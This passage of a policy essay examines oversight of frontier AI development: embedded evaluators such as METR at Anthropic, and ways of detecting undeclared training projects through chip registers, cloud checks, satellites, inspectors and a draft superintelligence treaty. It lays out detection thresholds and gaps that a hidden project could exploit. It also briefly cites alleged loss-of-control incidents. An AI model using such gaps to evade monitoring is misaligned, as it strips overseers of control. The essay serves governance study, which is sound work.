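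The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

The public does not have the messages or the investigation's findings, so it cannot tell which account is right. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who passes on secrets carelessly, even to a trusted evaluator. But whichever account is right, other employees may become more cautious, especially if they are unsure what they may share. OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty by publishing a rule on what staff may tell an evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who follows it.

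Balesni also described auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access during his last week there, although Altman had already promised them employee-like access. After the November agreements, all three researchers said that OpenAI had retreated from that promise.

### Bank examiners and a public board

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Large banks and frontier AI developers both know more about their own risks than any outsider does, and an examiner on site can spot trouble earlier than one who waits for the bank's reports. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect.

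American bank examiners work for public agencies that have a legal right to inspect a bank's records and can order the bank to change its behaviour. The bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. It can show a supervisor legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else, whereas METR does not have access to privileged documents.

METR has one advantage over bank examiners, whose reports normally stay confidential, because it publishes its findings. Examiners' legal powers also help only if they use them. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

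The team is also smaller than the resident teams at large banks, which have rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Jacob Krell of the cybersecurity firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Employee-level access gives the evaluators as many documents as an employee gets, and Krell expects them to spend most of their time keeping up.

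METR has some protection against financial pressure. It raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, and Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from owning shares in the company or depending on it financially. But AI companies supply the access and computing power METR needs for much of its research, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Goodfire has closer commercial ties to the industry. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the offer down.

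A public board could compel answers and would not need the companies' goodwill, though it would face political pressure. California has sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that the state's attorney general says showed a loss of control, and a court can order a company to hand over documents that it would not show an evaluator it had invited in. If METR found a dangerous model at Anthropic, it could warn the company and publish its conclusion, but it could not stop the training. The SAFE AI Act would back its government evaluators with the power to order a halt.

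A board could also compare companies across the industry, which embedded evaluators are poorly placed to do. METR's team at Anthropic cannot share its work even with METR colleagues on other projects with the company. That secrecy helps persuade Anthropic to give the team access to its files, but it could also stop anyone from noticing that two companies had hidden the same problem.

According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing a White House agreement on independent evaluations. The agreement does not by itself place evaluators inside the companies, and a developer that keeps its project secret will not invite an evaluator in.

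## Finding projects that nobody has declared

Writers have disagreed about whether anyone could build advanced AI in secret. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), McGinnis thought a treaty restricting AI would be even harder to verify than one banning nuclear weapons. He argued that building a bomb takes substantial infrastructure, whereas people can do AI research in a garage, and there are many possible routes to human-level AI. The economist James Miller agreed in *Singularity Rising* (2012) that AI would be easier to hide, and feared that most countries would therefore break such a treaty. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy replied in 2015 that leading research tends to need major investment, which even fairly limited surveillance might detect.

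Large data centres have since made Sotala and Yampolskiy's argument stronger. A training run at roughly the 2026 scale, 5 × 10^26 operations or five times New York's threshold, would take about 117 days on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at half their peak speed. It would cost about $700 million at the earlier assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW), roughly what 100,000 American homes use. Newer chips would do the same work with less electricity, but the run would still be too large to do in a garage.

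McGinnis's argument still applies to early research, much of which needs only a few chips. A system that found every large data centre could therefore miss the work that makes the next large training run possible. But Scher notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A secret group would eventually need more chips to test its ideas at a larger scale, and would then be easier to find.

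### Chip records and registers

A project that needs thousands of chips has to get them from somewhere. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million and reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

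Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these chips too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Any hidden cluster is probably much smaller, since the missing chips are unlikely to have a single owner.

A sales record may identify a chip's owner without giving its location. Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, has found the data centres that house only 15% of the chips. A chip register would supply the missing locations, and seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include one. Officials could register new chips at the factory, because TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced ones and only three companies make the fast memory they need.

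Registering chips that companies have already sold would be harder, because officials would have to compare sales records with what owners declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests also using information from companies that supply data centres with other specialised equipment.

### Checks on cloud customers

Only two of the eight proposals would make cloud companies check who their customers are, although many developers rent their computing. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, so it can calculate, without reading the customer's data, the most computing the customer could have done. For example, 2,000 H100s running at peak speed for 60 days perform about 1.0 × 10^25 operations, roughly the European Union's threshold. A law could require cloud companies to verify and report the identity of every customer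 who rents that much computing.

These checks could reveal developers that own no hardware and so would be missing from a chip register. They would not reveal what a customer was training. Each cloud company would see only its own customers, so an authority would have to combine the reports. Biden's order sought such reports only for foreign customers. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) goes further, proposing that the owners of AI hardware report computing use to both a national and an international agency.

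### Satellites and electricity

Satellites can photograph a data centre without its owner's cooperation, and Wasil and colleagues recommend infrared images because the chips give off a lot of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect a site of about 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 MW, if nobody is trying to hide it. A site of that size needs cooling equipment that would normally belong to a much larger building. The cooling equipment at a 1,000-chip site looks more like that of a hospital or a supermarket.

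The 10 MW figure comes from a single study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies have better images and more staff, so they may be able to find smaller sites.

Electricity records can help narrow the search, because a data centre uses a lot of power day and night. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, so heavy use is only a reason to look more closely. Investigators also need the cooperation of the power companies, which a government running a secret project could block.

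The number of candidate sites grows quickly as the minimum size falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, enough power for about 100 H100s. These figures include data centres that have nothing to do with AI, which an investigator would have to rule out.

Finding a project is less certain if its developers deliberately hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100s, but they can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000. They give no probability of finding one, because that depends on what intelligence agencies can do with all their methods combined.

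Combining methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of revealing a site (an invented figure), there would be about an 88% chance that at least one would succeed (1 − 0.5³). The improvement would be smaller if the same precautions defeated several methods.

### Inspectors and informants

An inspection can usually establish whether a suspected site is a data centre, since rows of servers and their cooling systems are obvious from inside. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing a building with its plans, as nuclear inspectors do. This could reveal a hidden room at an otherwise declared site.

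Countries may still be reluctant to use their inspection powers. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection of any site in another member country at short notice, and the other country cannot refuse. According to Scher, no country has ever used this right.

Informants can reveal projects too small to detect by satellite. Scher's model for rewarding them is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For people who expose a government's secret project, Scher also suggests asylum for their families. Investigators could also interview researchers and search their files, since most researchers keep records of their ideas and experiments.

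A ban would reduce the number of projects to look for, because most researchers and investors obey the law. Scher guesses informally that making frontier research a crime would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. In a field of 10,000 researchers, that would leave the equivalent of 100 to 1,000 people. Those who remained would be the most willing to break the law, and probably the hardest to find.

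### A treaty that counts chips in sixteens

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a full draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which might take decades. The draft sets different rules for training runs of different sizes.

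| Operations | Rule | Example from earlier sections |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No report or approval | The largest transformer of 2017 (2.3 × 10^19) |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Report in advance, with all code and data; inspectors must approve | GPT-3 (3 × 10^23) |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, apart from special exemptions | The 400-billion-parameter model (3.6 × 10^25) |

Developers could not get round the ban by continuing to train an older model, because the limit for that is 10^23 operations.

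Countries would also have to declare their chips. The draft applies to any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The threshold in Biden's reporting rule was about 6,000 times as high. Within 120 days, each country would move all such clusters into declared sites and send an international technical body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers. Countries would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

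American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and give written approval before a training run in the middle band could begin. The technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments, which would also run their own intelligence operations.

The draft allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year of suspected secret sites in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the treaty's executive council would have to approve each one unanimously. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory.

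### Finding clusters before they finish

Scher and colleagues plan to find the largest clusters first. The table compares their schedule with the time each cluster would need to reach the banned level of 10^24 operations. They assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers and run at half speed.

| Cluster, in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Target for registering it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
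| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For most sizes, the target falls just before a cluster could complete a banned training run. The largest clusters could finish one in an afternoon, so governments would have to know their locations before the treaty took effect. Scher and colleagues expect this to be feasible because intelligence agencies probably know them already. They also expect registering the smallest clusters to take much longer than the treaty's 120-day legal deadline.

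Chips that have left the official market are a particular problem because sales records would not lead inspectors to them. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. To find such chips, inspectors would need informants and investigations of the black market.

### Research that needs few chips

Limits on training would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to do more with less computing, so the draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. It would also keep a list of approved techniques, and inspectors would check that any training run above 10^22 operations used only techniques on the list. An unfamiliar technique could be a sign of secret research.

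Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in related fields. American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers, follow their job changes and place auditors in certain organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. Governments could plausibly keep track of that many people. By comparison, the leading AI conferences have about 70,000 attendees, and tens of millions of people may have some basic technical knowledge of AI.

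The transformer shows how difficult it would be to separate banned research from permitted research. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, it cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 7.2, so it is the kind of discovery the draft is meant to prevent. But the draft permits research on specific applications that does not advance general abilities, and in 2017 work on the transformer looked like research on translation.

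Watching researchers will also become less useful as AI does more of the research. Scher points out that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than people, though monitoring the systems would raise fewer legal and ethical objections.

### One laboratory for the world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes a single international institution, MAGIC, with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Its member countries would ban all other advanced AI projects, but not narrow AI, and would share the benefits of MAGIC's work.

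Both plans would need much the same methods to find undeclared projects, but the projects might differ. MAGIC's laboratory would keep making discoveries, so a spy or a former employee could help a secret project catch up quickly. Under the MIRI draft, there would be no such laboratory to steal from. But countries that shared in MAGIC's benefits would have less reason to cheat, and its staff could tell inspectors what a modern training run looks like.

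Hausenloy and colleagues do not address whether countries would accept such a ban or how to enforce it. Scher and colleagues doubt that any institution, even an international one, yet knows how to make superintelligence safe. But they mention a cautious, globally monitored project as one possible condition for ending their ban, so the world could adopt the two plans one after the other.

### What nuclear inspectors found

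The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already runs a similar system of declarations. Countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and facilities, and the agency's inspectors check these declarations. It monitors more than 700 facilities, using about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

According to the 2023 estimate, a treaty covering only data centres above 10 MW would involve about as many sites as the IAEA has, while one covering those above 0.1 MW would involve 14 to 43 times as many. A limit of 16 H100s would add even smaller sites. However, many of the data centres in the estimate contain no AI chips, and the draft treaty would bring scattered chips together to make them easier to monitor.

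North Korea is the clearest example of the IAEA finding undeclared work. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated plutonium once, producing about 90 grams. The agency's chemical analysis of samples indicated that North Korea had done so several times, and American satellite images showed two places where the country appeared to be hiding nuclear waste. The IAEA demanded a special inspection in February 1993. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested its first bomb in 2006.

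The agency detected the lie fairly quickly because plutonium leaves physical evidence. AI inspectors could similarly check a declared data centre by repeating part of a training run the owner had reported and comparing the results. A mismatch might mean the chips had been doing something else. But a training run at an undeclared site leaves no chemical trace to sample.

North Korea also shows that detection may not be enough, since the world knew about its nuclear programme for more than a decade before its first test. An AI project could move much faster. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) warns that even if countries agreed on rules for AI, difficulty verifying compliance might make a treaty unworkable.

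### Surveillance and state secrets

Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse a system that tracks researchers and controls access to computing. They argue that continuing without one is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could give one to ten people unrivalled power. To reduce the risk of abuse, they suggest limiting what officials may do with their powers and putting several countries in charge. Their comparison will mainly persuade people who expect superintelligence soon. Anyone who thinks it is unlikely would see the new powers as a large and immediate drawback.

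Countries also want to protect their military secrets. CNAS (2022), an American defence think tank, explains that the openness that reassures a rival can also reveal weaknesses in a country's forces. The draft treaty would therefore allow lighter inspections at sensitive sites, with more automated checks and less access for foreigners. This would make the treaty easier to accept, but a government planning a secret project might well put it at a military site, where inspections would be weakest.

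### If a major power refuses

No detection system can make the United States or China join a treaty. McGinnis thought that hostile countries would have more incentive to develop AI if the United States gave it up. Scher and colleagues agree that the United States would achieve little by stopping alone, and estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

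Most other countries are expected to follow if the two powers lead. Members could keep using AI chips under supervision, while countries outside the treaty would have trouble buying any. Taiwan could take part without signing, as it does with nuclear inspections under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

If a country continued anyway, the draft would allow sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centres. These threats might deter a small country, but carrying them out against a country with nuclear weapons could start the kind of war that Miller feared an AI race might cause. The treaty therefore depends heavily on the United States and China both wanting it to work, whatever their inspectors can find.

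### A shrinking target

The hardest problem for detection may be that training a given model takes less computing power each year. Even if the requirement falls by a factor of 3 a year, the slowest rate in Barnett's range, the 16-chip limit would have to drop below one chip within three years to keep covering the same models. Officials would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

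Better chips also make sites harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart report that each year chips do about 1.6 times as much work for the same electricity. If both trends continued, the power needed to produce a given ability in a given time would fall by a factor of 3 × 1.6 = 4.8 a year. A project that needs 130 MW today would need less than 6 MW in two years, which is below the size that Clymer's program could detect.

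Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other parts of a treaty do. Inspectors could still check declared chips one by one and follow new ones from the factory. The restrictions on research are meant to slow the decline in computing needs, but they are the hardest part of the draft to verify. If the restrictions failed, the search for data centres would fail too.

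The draft is also out of date in its treatment of existing models. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so inspectors could concentrate on stopping new training. By October 2026, METR believed that AI was responsible for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. A treaty signed now would have to focus much more on what people do with existing models, including those that anyone can download.

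### Diplomacy in late 2026

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for their treaty, and propose reaching it in stages. The United States and China would first track chips and research at home and share some of what they learned. Later they would exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems and data centres, and warn each other before large training runs.

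Some governments and developers have become more interested in international limits. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Neither the letter nor the essay committed a government to accept inspections.

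On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

The compact could be a useful place to start because the G20 includes both the United States and China. Its announced aims do not include a chip register or a search for undeclared data centres. Governments could add these later, but without them the compact would mostly produce information about developers that governments already know about.
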